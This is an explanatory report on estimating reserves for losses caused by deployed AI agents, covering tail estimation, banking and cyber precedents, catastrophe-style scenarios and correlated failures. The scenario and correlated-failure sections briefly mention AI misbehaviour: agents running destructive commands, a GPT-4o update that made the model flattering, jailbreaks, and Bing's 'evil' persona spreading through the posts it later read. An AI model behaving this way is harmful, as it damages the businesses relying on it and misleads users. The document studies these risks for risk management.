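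Including more losses reduces random error but can bias the estimate badly. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of losses are normally distributed, has a finite mean and variance. If those logarithms have a standard deviation of 2, the Hill estimator with unlimited data would give 0.9 from the largest 20% of losses, 1.2 from the largest 5% and 1.5 from the largest 1%. An analyst who used the largest 20% would wrongly conclude that the mean is infinite, because the estimate is below 1.

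A firm's threshold for recording losses can cause a different error. A firm might record only losses above $10,000 but fit a distribution that starts at zero. Shevchenko shows that ignoring the missing losses in this way typically leads to a large underestimate of capital. Fitting the distribution conditional on the loss being above $10,000 corrects this, but it assumes that the unrecorded losses follow the same distribution, which is doubtful if most losses go unrecorded.

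Shevchenko also mentions that controls could impose a maximum loss, which would make the shape parameter negative. For example, limiting an agent's payments to $250,000 a day would cap the loss from a fault, provided that people notice it within a day or so. A single tail fitted to losses from both that agent and one that can delete a customer database would describe neither well.

### How banks fared with the method

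Basel II, the international bank rules published in 2004, allowed banks to calculate operational-risk capital with their own models. Under this Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), a bank estimated the loss it would exceed in one year in 1,000. It had to draw on at least five years of its own losses (three when it first adopted the approach), losses at other banks, expert scenarios and measures of its internal controls.

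The higher confidence level increases the effect of any error in the tail index. In the example, moving from 99.5% to 99.9% raises the single-loss figure at an index of 1.5 from $4.6m to $13.6m. The top of the 95% interval rises from 40 times the bottom to 76 times.

Ames and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution to one category of real losses at a US bank. Very different versions of the distribution fitted the data almost equally well but implied capital of $500m, $1bn or $5bn. Scott contributed to the paper as a consultant to State Street, a bank subject to these rules, and banks had an interest in lower requirements. But this instability is what one would expect from the standard-error calculation.

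Sharing data also caused problems. ORX, a consortium of 65 financial firms, held records of about 350,000 losses but removed the names and descriptions, so banks had little information with which to argue that a loss was irrelevant to them. Fines for rigging LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark, could therefore raise the capital requirements of banks that had played no part in setting it. A record-breaking loss also tended to raise requirements across the industry, even after banks had fixed the weakness behind it.

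The most troubling fits had infinite means. The bank tail indices of 0.7 to 1.2 given earlier come from Moscadelli's *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, which used more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks. If one business line has an infinite mean, the expected loss of the whole bank is also infinite, so the model can't be used to set a provision. *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) examines the consequences for capital models, including whether diversification still reduces risk.

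These fits may exaggerate the danger. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* cites evidence that losses at individual banks have a finite mean and an infinite variance, and that the mean may become infinite only when analysts pool the data. Pooling small banks with very large ones widens the range of losses, which could make the tail look heavier than it is at any one bank. The estimate also depends on the choice of distribution. Shevchenko describes a study of US losses that used the g-and-h, a flexible four-parameter distribution, as an alternative. If losses follow that distribution, their tail approaches a GPD so slowly that a peaks-over-threshold estimate can be inaccurate even at a high threshold.

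In March 2016 the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* proposed abolishing the AMA because it was too complex and because banks' modelling practices differed so much that their capital figures were hard to compare. The committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) confirmed the decision and added that capital had been too low to cover some banks' losses in the financial crisis. It also said that the sources of such losses, including fines for misconduct, are hard to predict with internal models.

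The replacement multiplies a measure of the bank's income by a factor that reflects its losses over the past ten years. The factor rises more slowly than losses. If a bank starts with a factor of one and its average annual losses double, its requirement rises by about 24%. This limits the effect of a single large loss, but also of improved controls, which lower the ten-year average only gradually.

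An operator working out its own reserve faces the same statistical instability that banks faced under the AMA, and it has far fewer losses to fit a distribution to. Part of the case against the AMA doesn't apply, though, because the operator has no supervisor to satisfy and less reason to pick the distribution that gives the lowest reserve.

### Tail estimates for cyber losses

No one has yet measured a tail index for agent losses. The nearest substitute is the index for cyber losses, which also involve software, stolen or misused permissions and damaged data. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* cites Eling and Wirfs (2019) and Eling and Schnell (2020) for the range of 0.6 to 0.7 given earlier.

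*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) applied the peaks-over-threshold method and the Hill estimator to financial losses from cyber events between 2008 and 2020. It found tail indices below 1, largely regardless of business sector or type of event, and concluded that tails this heavy could make cyber risk uninsurable.

*Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) used 9,015 records from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a public list of data breaches. A GPD fitted them best, with a "Pareto index" of 0.1862. If that number is the tail index, the tail is far heavier than in the other studies. If it is the GPD's shape, the tail index is its reciprocal, 5.4, and the tail is fairly light. The paper describes the number as the exponent of a power law, which suggests the tail index, but analysts often report the shape when they fit a GPD. Anyone using a published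 index should check which of the two it is.

Selective reporting could also explain some of the very low estimates. Suppose the true index is 1, a tenth of $10,000 losses become public, and the chance of a loss becoming public rises with its size to the power of 0.3. All losses above about $21.5m would then become public. Below that size, the public losses would appear to have an index of 0.7. Raising the threshold to $1m would not remove the bias, because some losses above $1m would still go unreported.

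Applying the cyber range to agents gives very large figures. At an index of 0.7, the example's single-loss figure is $5.2bn. But an operator can check such a low index against its own experience fairly quickly. At that index, the portfolio would have about two losses a year above $1m, so the chance of a year without one would be 14%, and the chance of three such years in a row would be 0.3%. An operator that had gone three years without one could rule out 0.7 for its ordinary losses. It could not rule out an index of 1.2, which would produce only one loss above $1m every five years.

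The cyber estimates are a reason to consider an infinite mean for agent losses. They do not justify making it the main assumption, because attackers choose their targets and often look for the most valuable data, whereas an agent's mistakes depend on its tasks and permissions.

### When pooling increases risk

An insurer normally needs less capital per policy as it writes more policies. For Pareto losses, this holds only if the tail index a is above 1. Suppose n firms each have one independent loss and share the total equally. For a very large amount x, a firm's share exceeds x mainly when one of the losses exceeds nx. Each loss is n^a times less likely to exceed nx than x, but there are n losses. Sharing therefore multiplies a firm's chance of paying more than x by n^(1 − a).

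When ten firms share their losses, the chance that a firm must pay a very large amount falls by about two thirds at a tail index of 1.5, stays about the same at 1, and doubles at 0.7. Each firm pays less for its own losses but also pays part of every other firm's, and when the index is below 1, the extra payments outweigh the saving.

Economists noticed this possibility in the 1960s and 1970s, and Ibragimov (2005) proved it for a family known as stable distributions. *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, by Chen, Embrechts and Wang, proves it for infinite-mean Pareto losses of every size. For example, suppose two firms face independent Pareto losses with an index of 1 and a minimum of $10,000. Alone, each firm has a 1% chance of losing more than $1m. If they share losses equally, each pays more than $1m whenever either loss exceeds $1.99m, because the other is at least $10,000. The chance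 of that is slightly above 1%, and cases where both losses are fairly large raise the total chance of paying more than $1m to 1.03%.

The proof also covers losses that occur only if a rare event triggers them, which is closer to an insurance portfolio in which most policies have no claim. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that each step toward a more even spread of exposure makes the total loss larger, so an insurer cannot solve the problem by diversifying further. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2025) describes later work that extends the result to Pareto losses with different distributions.

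The main objection to models with an infinite mean is that policy limits and finite wealth cap every real loss. Any cap makes the mean finite, so a large enough pool will reduce risk. The required size depends on the cap.

Suppose the tail index is 0.7 and the smallest loss is $10,000. Without a policy limit, the 99.5% VaR of one loss is $19m, and the VaR of the average of 100 independent losses is about $140m. With a limit of $10m per loss, the VaR of one loss is $10m and the VaR of the average is about $0.6m. Pooling lowers the VaR in the limited case because one loss in 126 reaches the limit, so a pool of 100 includes much of the range of possible payouts.

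A cap based on the world's wealth has almost no effect on the results of an insurer with a few thousand claims, because only about one loss in 400,000 reaches a maximum of $1 trillion. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* cites a similar finding by Ibragimov and Walden (2007), who showed that diversification still makes the total more spread out for some infinite-mean losses if the cap is high enough. Chen and colleagues have also extended their own result to bounded Pareto losses.

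The objection therefore holds for an insurer with low limits and many independent policies, but not for an operator whose own losses are uncapped. A policy limit makes the insurer's tail manageable partly by leaving losses above the limit with the customer.

### Borrowed data, priors and judgement

A firm with few losses can borrow the tail index and use its own records for everything else. Ames and colleagues similarly suggest that bank regulators, who can see data from the whole industry, set the shape of the severity distribution and that each bank fit the scale. If the example's index were fixed at 1.2, the only remaining uncertainty would be the number of losses, and the single-loss figure would lie between about $16m and $26m. This narrow range is misleading if the borrowed index is wrong, but borrowing the index still makes firms' figures comparable and stops one bad year from multiplying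 the reserve.

**Bayesian priors.** A Bayesian estimate combines outside information with the firm's own losses and gives more weight to its own losses as they accumulate. The outside information takes the form of a prior, a distribution of plausible values for the index before the firm looks at its data. For Pareto losses, a convenient prior works like a set of imaginary past losses. Suppose the operator reads the cyber and banking evidence as worth ten losses with an index of 1. Its own 50 losses give an estimate of 1.5. The calculation has three steps:

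1. Add the real and imaginary losses: 50 + 10 = 60.
2. Add up their logarithms. The real losses contribute 50/1.5 = 33.3 and the imaginary ones 10/1 = 10, which makes 43.3.
3. Divide 60 by 43.3 to get an index of 1.38.

The single-loss figure rises from $4.6m to $7.7m, but this calculation still uses 1.38 as the true index. Shevchenko recommends using the whole range of plausible values. Averaging the chance of a large loss over that range, with each index weighted by its probability, raises the single-loss figure to about $13m. It rises because a lower index increases the chance of a huge loss by much more than an equally likely higher index reduces it.

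The choice of ten imaginary losses is arbitrary. With 20, the index would be 1.31 and the simpler single-loss figure $11m. The operator should publish the prior and show how the answer changes with it. Choosing some weight for outside evidence is unavoidable, because ignoring it means giving it a weight of zero.

**Expert judgement.** Engineers may be able to say how often a failure would cost more than $1m, even though few could sensibly estimate a tail index. If the answer is one in 500 failures that cost more than $10,000, the index is 1.35 and the single-loss figure is $9m. If it is one in 200, the index is 1.15 and the figure is $30m. Experts could easily disagree by that much, so it is worth asking several separately before they discuss their answers.

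Ames and colleagues note that workshops with experts also reveal ways to improve controls, which a fitted curve cannot do. US regulators were wary of expert judgement because banks could use it to lower their capital. Banks believed that regulators would accept judgement only as a reason to hold more capital, so they had little reward for improving controls. An operator could avoid both problems by letting judgement lower the reserve only when experts can name a control that now prevents the loss and someone has tested that control.

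None of these methods justifies a single precise number. In the example, the operator's own data support an estimate of about $6m, with a 95% interval of $2m to $55m, assuming independent Pareto losses. Even this interval is too narrow, because it leaves out the chance that the losses don't follow a Pareto distribution.

The range also helps the operator decide whether to pay for more certainty. Holding $55m instead of $6m would cost about $2.9m a year at a 6% cost of capital. If limiting what its agents can spend or delete would cost less than that, the limits are the better use of the money.

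## Building loss scenarios as catastrophe modellers do

A distribution fitted to past losses is a poor guide to an event that has never happened, such as a faulty update reaching hundreds of agents in a day. Property insurers have the same problem with hurricanes, because the storm that could ruin them may strike a particular city only once in a century. Since the late 1980s, specialist firms have sold them catastrophe models, which simulate possible disasters and calculate what each would cost a given insurer. The method can be adapted to agents, but the models have missed some very large losses.

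### The four parts of a catastrophe model

A catastrophe model combines:

1. A catalogue of possible events, each with an annual rate (how many times a year it occurs on average).
2. The exposure, meaning what the insurer covers, where it is and what it is worth.
3. The vulnerability of each kind of property, meaning how much damage an event of a given strength does to it.
4. The policy terms, such as deductibles and limits, which determine how much of the damage the insurer pays for.

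Take an invented insurer that covers houses worth $200,000 each. Owners pay the first $10,000 of any damage, and the catalogue has five storms:

| Event | Annual rate | Houses hit | Damage per house | Insurer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak storm, open coast | 0.1 | 1,000 | $20,000 | $10m |
| Weak storm, city | 0.04 | 4,000 | $20,000 | $40m |
| Strong storm, open coast | 0.02 | 1,000 | $110,000 | $100m |
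| Strong storm, city | 0.004 | 4,000 | $110,000 | $400m |
| Extreme storm, city | 0.002 | 6,000 | $160,000 | $900m |

Modellers call the expected loss the average annual loss. It is the sum of each loss multiplied by its rate. Here it is $8m.

The exceedance curve gives the rate at which the insurer loses a given amount or more. Modellers build it by adding up the event rates, starting with the worst event. Losses of $900m or more have a rate of 0.002, or once in 500 years. The rate is 0.006 for $400m or more, or once in 167 years, and 0.026 for $100m or more, or once in 38 years. The one-in-200 loss is $400m, because the running total passes 0.005 at the strong city storm. This curve covers single events. The total cost of a year comes from a simulation like the one in the loss distribution approach, and in this example it gives the same one-in-200 figure.

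If the true rate of the strong city storm is 0.002, the average annual loss falls by only a tenth, to $7.2m, but the one-in-200 loss drops to $100m. A real catalogue has thousands of events and a smoother curve, but its one-in-200 loss still depends on the rates of rare events.

The method's main advantage over curve fitting is that each part can come from a different record. A century of storm tracks is still useful for estimating losses in a city that has tripled in size since its last bad storm, even though the city's old claims are not. Similarly, an operator can combine a developer's history of faulty updates with a current inventory of its own agents.

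### Andrew, Katrina and the Thai floods

Few insurers relied on catastrophe models before 1992. Most judged their hurricane risk from past claims, which came from a few quiet decades when far fewer people lived on the Florida coast. A 1986 industry study had used a $7bn hurricane as its extreme case. When Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami on 24 August 1992, the modelling firm AIR told its clients within hours that insured losses could exceed $13bn. The final figure was about $15.5bn, and by the usual count eleven insurers failed.

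The models did much worse with Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Modelling firms' early estimates were mostly between $10bn and $25bn, but insurers paid about $41bn. All four parts of the models contributed to the error. The catalogues had storms like Katrina but not the levee failures that flooded New Orleans. Some insurers had recorded casinos on floating barges as ordinary buildings on land. The damage estimates understated the storm surge and the rise in building costs when a whole region rebuilds at once, which insurers call demand surge. Owners and insurers also went to court over policy terms, because home insurance covered wind but not flood and they disagreed about which had destroyed a house.

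In 2011, floods in Thailand covered seven industrial estates near Bangkok, where factories made car parts and a large share of the world's hard drives. Estimates of the insured losses range from $12bn to $16bn, similar to those from Hurricane Andrew before adjusting for inflation. Hardly any insurer had a model of Thai flooding, and many did not know how much factory property they covered on that flood plain.

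Modelled losses can also change sharply without a new disaster. When the modelling firm RMS revised its US hurricane model in 2011, partly because it concluded that storms stay stronger inland, some insurers' modelled losses for the same houses more than doubled. The new model may well have been better, but the size of the change shows that the earlier figures, which insurers had used to set their capital, were much less certain than they looked.

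Catastrophe models solved the problem that Hurricane Andrew exposed: insurers had not added up how much they covered in the path of a single storm. Howden Re's *Cygenesis* (2026) notes that the property market absorbed later storms, including Harvey, Irma and Maria in 2017, with less disruption than those of the early 2000s. But it attributes this to the market's size, diversification and capital, so the models deserve only part of the credit. About a dozen insurers in Louisiana still failed after the hurricanes of 2020 and 2021, when hurricane models were more than 30 years old. Most were small companies with much of their business on one coast, and even a good model could do little to help those that bought too little reinsurance.

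Models can still miss some loss events. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses* (2026) tracks the percentage of each year's reported insured losses that the firm's models cover. Anyone who uses a model for losses from AI agents should track a similar percentage.

### Why cyber events are harder to model

Cyber insurers had to use the same method. Zhu (2026) observes in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that cyber insurance matured through scenarios and catastrophe models before it had much claims data, and expects agent insurance to develop the same way.

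Cyber risk is harder to manage than hurricane risk. Attackers, unlike storms, adapt when defences improve, so a rate estimated from past attacks soon goes out of date. Selling policies in Seattle as well as Miami can limit an insurer's hurricane losses, but it may not limit cyber losses, because firms in both cities may run the same software. The Geneva Association (2023) warns that one cyber incident can harm organisations in many regions at the same time and lead to claims under several kinds of policy.

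Exposure also changes during an event. In Moody's example, a newly disclosed software flaw affects a million companies, and that number falls quickly over the following weeks and months as companies fix it, some much faster than others. Exposure to a faulty base-model update grows instead, because more deployments receive it every hour until the developer withdraws it.

### The CrowdStrike outage

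The closest precedent for such an update was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update with a coding flaw that crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike released a fix in about an hour, according to Guy Carpenter's *A Closer Look* (2024), but airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights over the next few days.

None of the leading cyber models fully covered the CrowdStrike outage. Guy Carpenter (2024), a reinsurance broker, explains that the modelling firms knew too little about companies' software supply chains, and that no model included an accidental failure at CrowdStrike. The broker adapted events already in the models' catalogues. It matched their reach to CrowdStrike's market share and the affected versions of Windows, chose outages of similar length, and counted only losses from business interruption, since nobody had stolen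 or encrypted any data. Two modelling firms, CyberCube and Guidewire Cyence, produced their own estimates.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4bn, of which insurance would cover 10% to 20%. Carrier Management (2024) reported a figure from Property Claim Services (PCS), a Verisk unit that surveys insurers after catastrophes.

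| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $372m to $1.4bn | Insured losses, excluding CrowdStrike's own insurance |
| Guidewire Cyence | $1bn to $3bn | All economic losses |
| Guy Carpenter | $300m to $1bn | Insured losses |
| Parametrix | $540m to $1.08bn | Insured losses of the Fortune 500 |
| PCS | At least $250m | Insured losses |

All of these figures date from the weeks after the outage. The PCS figure, which came from asking the market, is the closest to an actual loss. A year later, Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on* reported that industry sources considered the financial impact negligible. That suggests a loss near the bottom of the modelled ranges, though "negligible" is relative. Even a $1bn loss would have been only about 6% of the industry's annual cyber premiums, which Guy Carpenter put at $15.8bn.

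Policy terms help to explain why insurers paid so little. Cyber policies usually cover lost business only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours. Suppose a ten-hour outage costs a company $10,000 an hour. If the policy pays only for time after the waiting period, the company receives $60,000 with a four-hour wait and nothing with a 12-hour one. A modeller who knew everything about the update but guessed the waiting periods could therefore badly misjudge what insurers would pay.

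The speed of the fix mattered for the same reason. CrowdStrike found and reversed its faulty update within about an hour, and the crashes were obvious. An agent that corrupts records without causing crashes could go unnoticed for weeks.

### How far cyber models disagree

When modelling firms first compared their cyber models in public, in 2019, they had reached no consensus on how likely or how costly extreme events were, according to RMS (2019). Four years later, Guy Carpenter ran three commercial models on one hypothetical global portfolio. Carrier Management (2023) reported the results:

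| | Lowest model | Highest model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-50 loss | $5.5bn | $24.4bn | 4.4 |
| One-in-200 loss | $15.6bn | $33.4bn | 2.1 |

The models agree better about the rarer event, which is odd because there is less evidence for it. Policy limits may explain this, because they cap insured losses in every model once an event is large enough. In that case, the agreement would not mean that anyone knows how often such events happen. The insurer Coalition also criticises the hypothetical portfolio, because using a company's region and revenue in place of the technology it runs can distort or inflate the modelled losses.

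The estimates also change over time. A later Guy Carpenter analysis put the one-in-200 loss as high as $46bn, 38% more than a year earlier (Insurance Insider's *Global 1-in-200-year cyber industry loss could hit $46bn*). Market growth could explain some of the increase, but Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) found that the effect of coverage on the disagreement is likely to fluctuate as modelling firms react to recent events.

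Actual losses have so far been too small to settle the matter. Howden Re asked how often cyber insurers should have a year as bad, relative to their premiums, as property insurers' worst hurricane years, such as 2005 and 2017. A curve based on CyberCube's model implies about once in 10 to 18 years. No cyber year has come close, including 2017, when the NotPetya malware spread around the world. But even if the model is right, there is a 35% chance of going ten years without a one-in-ten-year loss, so this is only weak evidence that the model is too pessimistic.

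The insurer CFC says claims from small businesses suggest that insurers may pay less after mass attacks than the models assume (Insurance Insider's *CFC*). But the Cyber Industry Steering Group's *Multi-client targeted attacks* calls one type of attack the "missing link" of the models, and adding events to a catalogue can only raise its losses. For the US alone, Guy Carpenter (2025) estimates that a one-in-100 event would cost insurers $9.9bn, or 2.5 to 3 times what NotPetya would cost them today. The comparison with NotPetya helps readers judge whether the estimate is believable.

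Smaller events may also add up to a large loss within a year. Guy Carpenter counted five mid-sized events between May 2023 and the CrowdStrike outage, and estimated that together they could cost more than 10% of the industry's premiums if they occurred in a single year. It also found that estimates differ more between models for such events than for the largest ones. An operator with a small reserve could likewise lose more to several moderate faults in one year than to the single disaster it planned for.

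### Published scenarios for AI losses

Insurers' published AI scenarios are at an earlier stage than their cyber ones. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Understanding AI Exposures* (2026) reports a mid-2025 survey in which 144 respondents, nearly all underwriters, judged the likelihood and severity of AI loss scenarios in four types of insurance: professional indemnity, cyber, product recall, and accident and health. CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios* reports that professional indemnity, which covers bad advice and faulty professional work, had the highest potential impact. Such ratings help an insurer decide which scenarios to build first, but to size a reserve it also needs a rate and a dollar loss for each scenario.

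The Lloyd's market has a more developed format for other risks. With the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, it publishes scenarios at three levels of severity. In the pandemic scenario from Lloyd's (2024), global economic losses over five years range from $7.3tn at the mildest level to $41.7tn at the most extreme. Lloyd's values the scenarios as an aid to creative thinking about plausible futures, not as accurate predictions. It also requires its insurers to run a separate set of disaster scenarios. The Bank of England may run a stress exercise on AI.

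A failure in a shared base model is hard to include in an event catalogue. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, point out that a model failure, unlike a hurricane, has no external trigger or measurable strength. The large developers publish status pages and reports on past failures, but too few to give a reliable failure rate.

Trout and colleagues call on modelling firms, research institutes and UK authorities to start developing formal AI scenarios, and want each one to include:

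- a definition of the event and the channels through which losses spread;
- the probable maximum loss, and the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years;
- the attachment point, which is the size of loss at which reinsurance starts to pay;
- any stop-loss cover, which protects an insurer against a bad total for the year;
- the retrocession needed, meaning the cover that reinsurers buy for themselves;
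- the capital that the event would use up.

This list is demanding, and most of it concerns insurers and reinsurers. Trout and colleagues note that insurers meanwhile manage the risk by excluding large outages at model providers and keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. An operator can use a shorter list: the event, its reach, its cost and how much of the reserve it would consume.

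### A faulty update, part by part

Suppose a developer releases a base-model update that makes agents run destructive commands they should have refused. The figures are illustrative and use the portfolio of 1,000 deployments:

1. The event is the faulty update, which someone judges to happen once in 20 years. It reaches 60% of deployments before the developer withdraws it.
2. The exposure is the 1,000 deployments, of which 600 receive the update. Half of those have permission to alter production systems, the live systems that a business runs on, which leaves 300.
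3. The vulnerability is $50,000 for each of the 300, so the total damage is $15m.
4. The policy terms don't matter to an operator that bears its own losses, which pays the full $15m. An insurer whose customers pay the first $10,000 of each loss would pay $12m, or $10m if it had also capped its payments for any one event at that amount.

This event would cause 300 losses within about a day, compared with the portfolio's usual 40 in a year.

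The scenario adds $750,000 to the average annual loss at a rate of one in 20, and $150,000 at one in 100. But at any rate above one in 200, the one-in-200 loss is at least $15m, so establishing that minimum doesn't require choosing between the two rates. How far the loss exceeds $15m depends on the portfolio's other losses and how closely they are linked to this one.

The 60% is the least satisfactory figure, because it combines how quickly deployments install an update with how long the developer takes to notice the fault. These are better estimated separately. If deployments install an update at random times, after 24 hours on average, the share that has installed it after t hours is 1 − e^(−t/24), which is 60% at 22 hours. If the developer withdrew the update after 11 hours, it would reach 37% of deployments and cost $9.2m.

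| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments on the base model | 1,000 | Measured, from the inventory |
| Share that can alter production systems | 50% | Measured, by testing credentials |
| Average time to take up an update | 24 hours | Measured, from version logs |
| Time until withdrawal | 22 hours | Judgement, guided by past withdrawals |
| Share of exposed agents that cause a loss | 100% | Judgement, guided by tests |
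| Cost of each loss | $50,000 | Partly measured, from unrelated failures |
| Annual rate | 1 in 20 | Judgement |

The measured inputs would take an operator a few days to collect, but the others need more care. In 2025, as Trout and colleagues recount, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model more flattering, and reversed it a week later. A fault that lasted a week would reach almost every deployment in the example, causing 500 losses and $25m of damage. People would probably notice deleted databases sooner than flattery, but they could take longer to notice a slight error in invoices.

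The scenario also assumes that every exposed agent does damage, which is pessimistic. If only one in five met the situation that triggers the fault, there would be 60 losses and the cost would be $3m. An operator could test the assumption by running a deliberately impaired agent on a copy of its systems.

The $50,000 estimate could be too low because it comes from failures that happened one at a time. If 300 organisations all needed database specialists in the same week, repairs would take longer and cost more, as they did after Katrina. A 30% increase would bring the total to $19.5m.

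The rate is the hardest part to estimate. If the developer has released 40 updates without a fault of this kind, the chance per update could still be as high as 7% (at 95% confidence). At ten updates a year, the record alone is therefore consistent with any rate from zero to about 0.7 faults a year.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Expert elicitation is a set of methods for getting such numbers from people who know the systems. A single best guess hides how unsure the expert is, so it is better to ask for three figures: a low one with a 5% chance that the truth is below it, a middle one that is equally likely to be too high or too low, and a high one with a 5% chance that the truth is above it.

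The ranges experts give are usually too narrow. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke set out his method of allowing for this. The organiser includes test questions that the organiser can answer but the experts can't, and gives more weight to experts whose ranges contain the true answer about as often as they should. For AI agents, the test questions could be about how long developers took to reverse particular faulty updates.

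Suppose three engineers estimate the time until withdrawal, and also answer ten test questions:

| | Low | Middle | High | True answers within range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 4 hours | 10 hours | 24 hours | 8 of 10 |
| Engineer B | 12 hours | 24 hours | 60 hours | 9 of 10 |
| Engineer C | 20 hours | 22 hours | 24 hours | 3 of 10 |

Engineer C should get little or no weight, despite sounding the most certain. A range that leaves out 5% at each end should contain the true value about nine times in ten, and a simple average would treat C's certainty as information without checking it against that standard. With the other inputs unchanged, A's middle estimate gives a loss of $8.5m, B's middle estimate gives $15.8m, and B's high estimate gives $23m. The reserve calculation should keep this whole spread, because averaging the middle estimates would discard the chance of a very slow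 withdrawal.

Researchers disagree about how much the weighting helps. Cooke and his colleagues found that it usually beat a plain average on questions held back from the scoring, while Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, found little consistent advantage in an earlier check. The method also depends on the test questions resembling the real one. Someone who knows how long past outages lasted may not know how often a new kind of fault will occur. There are hardly any suitable test questions for the annual rate, so it is more honest to run the calculation at several rates and show how the results differ.

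### Working backwards from ruin

All these methods start from an event that somebody thought of. A reverse stress test starts from the firm's failure and works back to what could cause it. UK financial regulators have required banks and insurers to run these tests since 2010.

If the operator holds a reserve of $10m, the test begins with different ways to lose that amount:

| Number of losses | Cost of each | What could cause it |
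|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10m | One agent with access to a main bank account, or a credential that opens many systems |
| 200 | $50,000 | A faulty update that stays in use for more than about 12 hours |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | Something that affects every deployment, whatever its permissions |

In the scenario above, a faulty update that reaches 40% of deployments causes 200 losses, which takes 12.3 hours at the assumed speed. The operator can now ask whether it could detect and block such an update overnight, a much more practical question than how often faulty updates occur.

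The thousand small losses are harder to explain, so they are the most likely to reveal something new. They could occur if the developer abruptly withdrew the base model, because every deployment would stop and staff would have to do the work by hand. A fault in the agents cannot be the cause, because half of the agents can't alter anything important. Trout and colleagues' sources of accumulation include model withdrawal and a court ruling that expands liability for everyone who uses agents, both of which a catalogue of technical failures would omit.

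An insurer could have found its exposure to the Thai floods this way without a flood model. If it had asked how it could lose $1bn outside the countries it had modelled, it would have been led to add up the factories it covered on one flood plain. It would have needed good records of where the factories were, and a reverse stress test of agents depends on the inventory in the same way.

A reverse stress test gives no probabilities, and people can invent a disaster large enough to exhaust any reserve. Some of these disasters will be too large for a firm to reserve against and may need a public backstop. For the rest, changing the system is often easier than agreeing on how often they would happen. If the operator made half its deployments wait a week before taking any update, and someone noticed the fault within that week, the same faulty release would reach 300 deployments instead of 600.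 The loss would fall from $15m to $7.5m, which the $10m reserve could cover.

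## Correlated failures among agents that share a base model

The faulty update in the last example cost $15m because 300 deployments failed for the same reason within about a day. A portfolio of 1,000 deployments has a fairly steady number of failures each year if the failures are unrelated. If they share a cause, the long-run average can be the same, but with few failures in most years and a ruinous number in one, so the reserve may have to be several times larger.

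### How agents fail together

A bad update can affect every deployment that installs it, even without a coding error. The update that made GPT-4o more flattering, for example, was deliberate. Trout and colleagues add that a new model can change the risk for everyone just by giving agents new capabilities.

Attackers can also exploit one weakness in many agents. Trout and colleagues describe a flaw that affected every agent built with Agentforce, Salesforce's agent software, and could have leaked customer records. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, may work on several companies' models. A flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software, could expose agents whatever model they run on. So far, attacks that work across providers have appeared only in researchers' demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss.

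Agents also stop together when a provider or its cloud host has an outage, or when a government orders a model off the market. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the US, including those on Anthropic's staff, so the company disabled both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic received the order at 5:21 that afternoon, so customers had almost no time to prepare. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July, but Anthropic was still widening access to Mythos 5 in stages (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's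 Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 deployments had run on Fable 5 and that each cost $500 a day in manual work while it was down. Nineteen days of downtime would have cost $3.8m. If the operator had moved them all to another model within a day, the cost would have been $200,000.

It is hard to say how often businesses will lose access to a base model. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration has not published its framework for AI models, so it is unclear which models the framework covers. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) warns businesses inside and outside the US that they may lose access to the most advanced American models.

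A court ruling that expands liability would affect operators whatever model they use. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring liability and property insurance markets close to collapse in the 1980s. If a ruling raised the average cost of a failure from $50,000 to $75,000, a year with 40 failures would cost $3m instead of $2m, even though the agents behaved no differently.

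Finally, agents can fail together by reacting to one another. Trout and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an "evil" character and posted the results online. The chatbot picked up those posts in later conversations, which made the character easier to bring out. Agents that trade, negotiate or share files could pass on more expensive mistakes. If each failure causes 0.5 further failures on average, ten initial failures lead to a total of 20. At 0.9 the total is 100, and at 1 or more the failures can continue until no agents are left to fail or somebody stops them. Trout and colleagues expect that no more than 50 people in the world study such failures full time.

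### How concentrated the providers are

Trout and colleagues say that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They cite Menlo Ventures' *2025* (2025), which combines a survey of about 500 US decision-makers with a market model. It puts Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%, or 88% in total. But these are shares of businesses' use of models through APIs, the interfaces that let other software call a model, not shares of deployments. A company with one heavily used agent counts for more than several companies with lightly used ones. Menlo Ventures also found that only 16% of enterprise deployments were true agents, so concentration among agents could be different.

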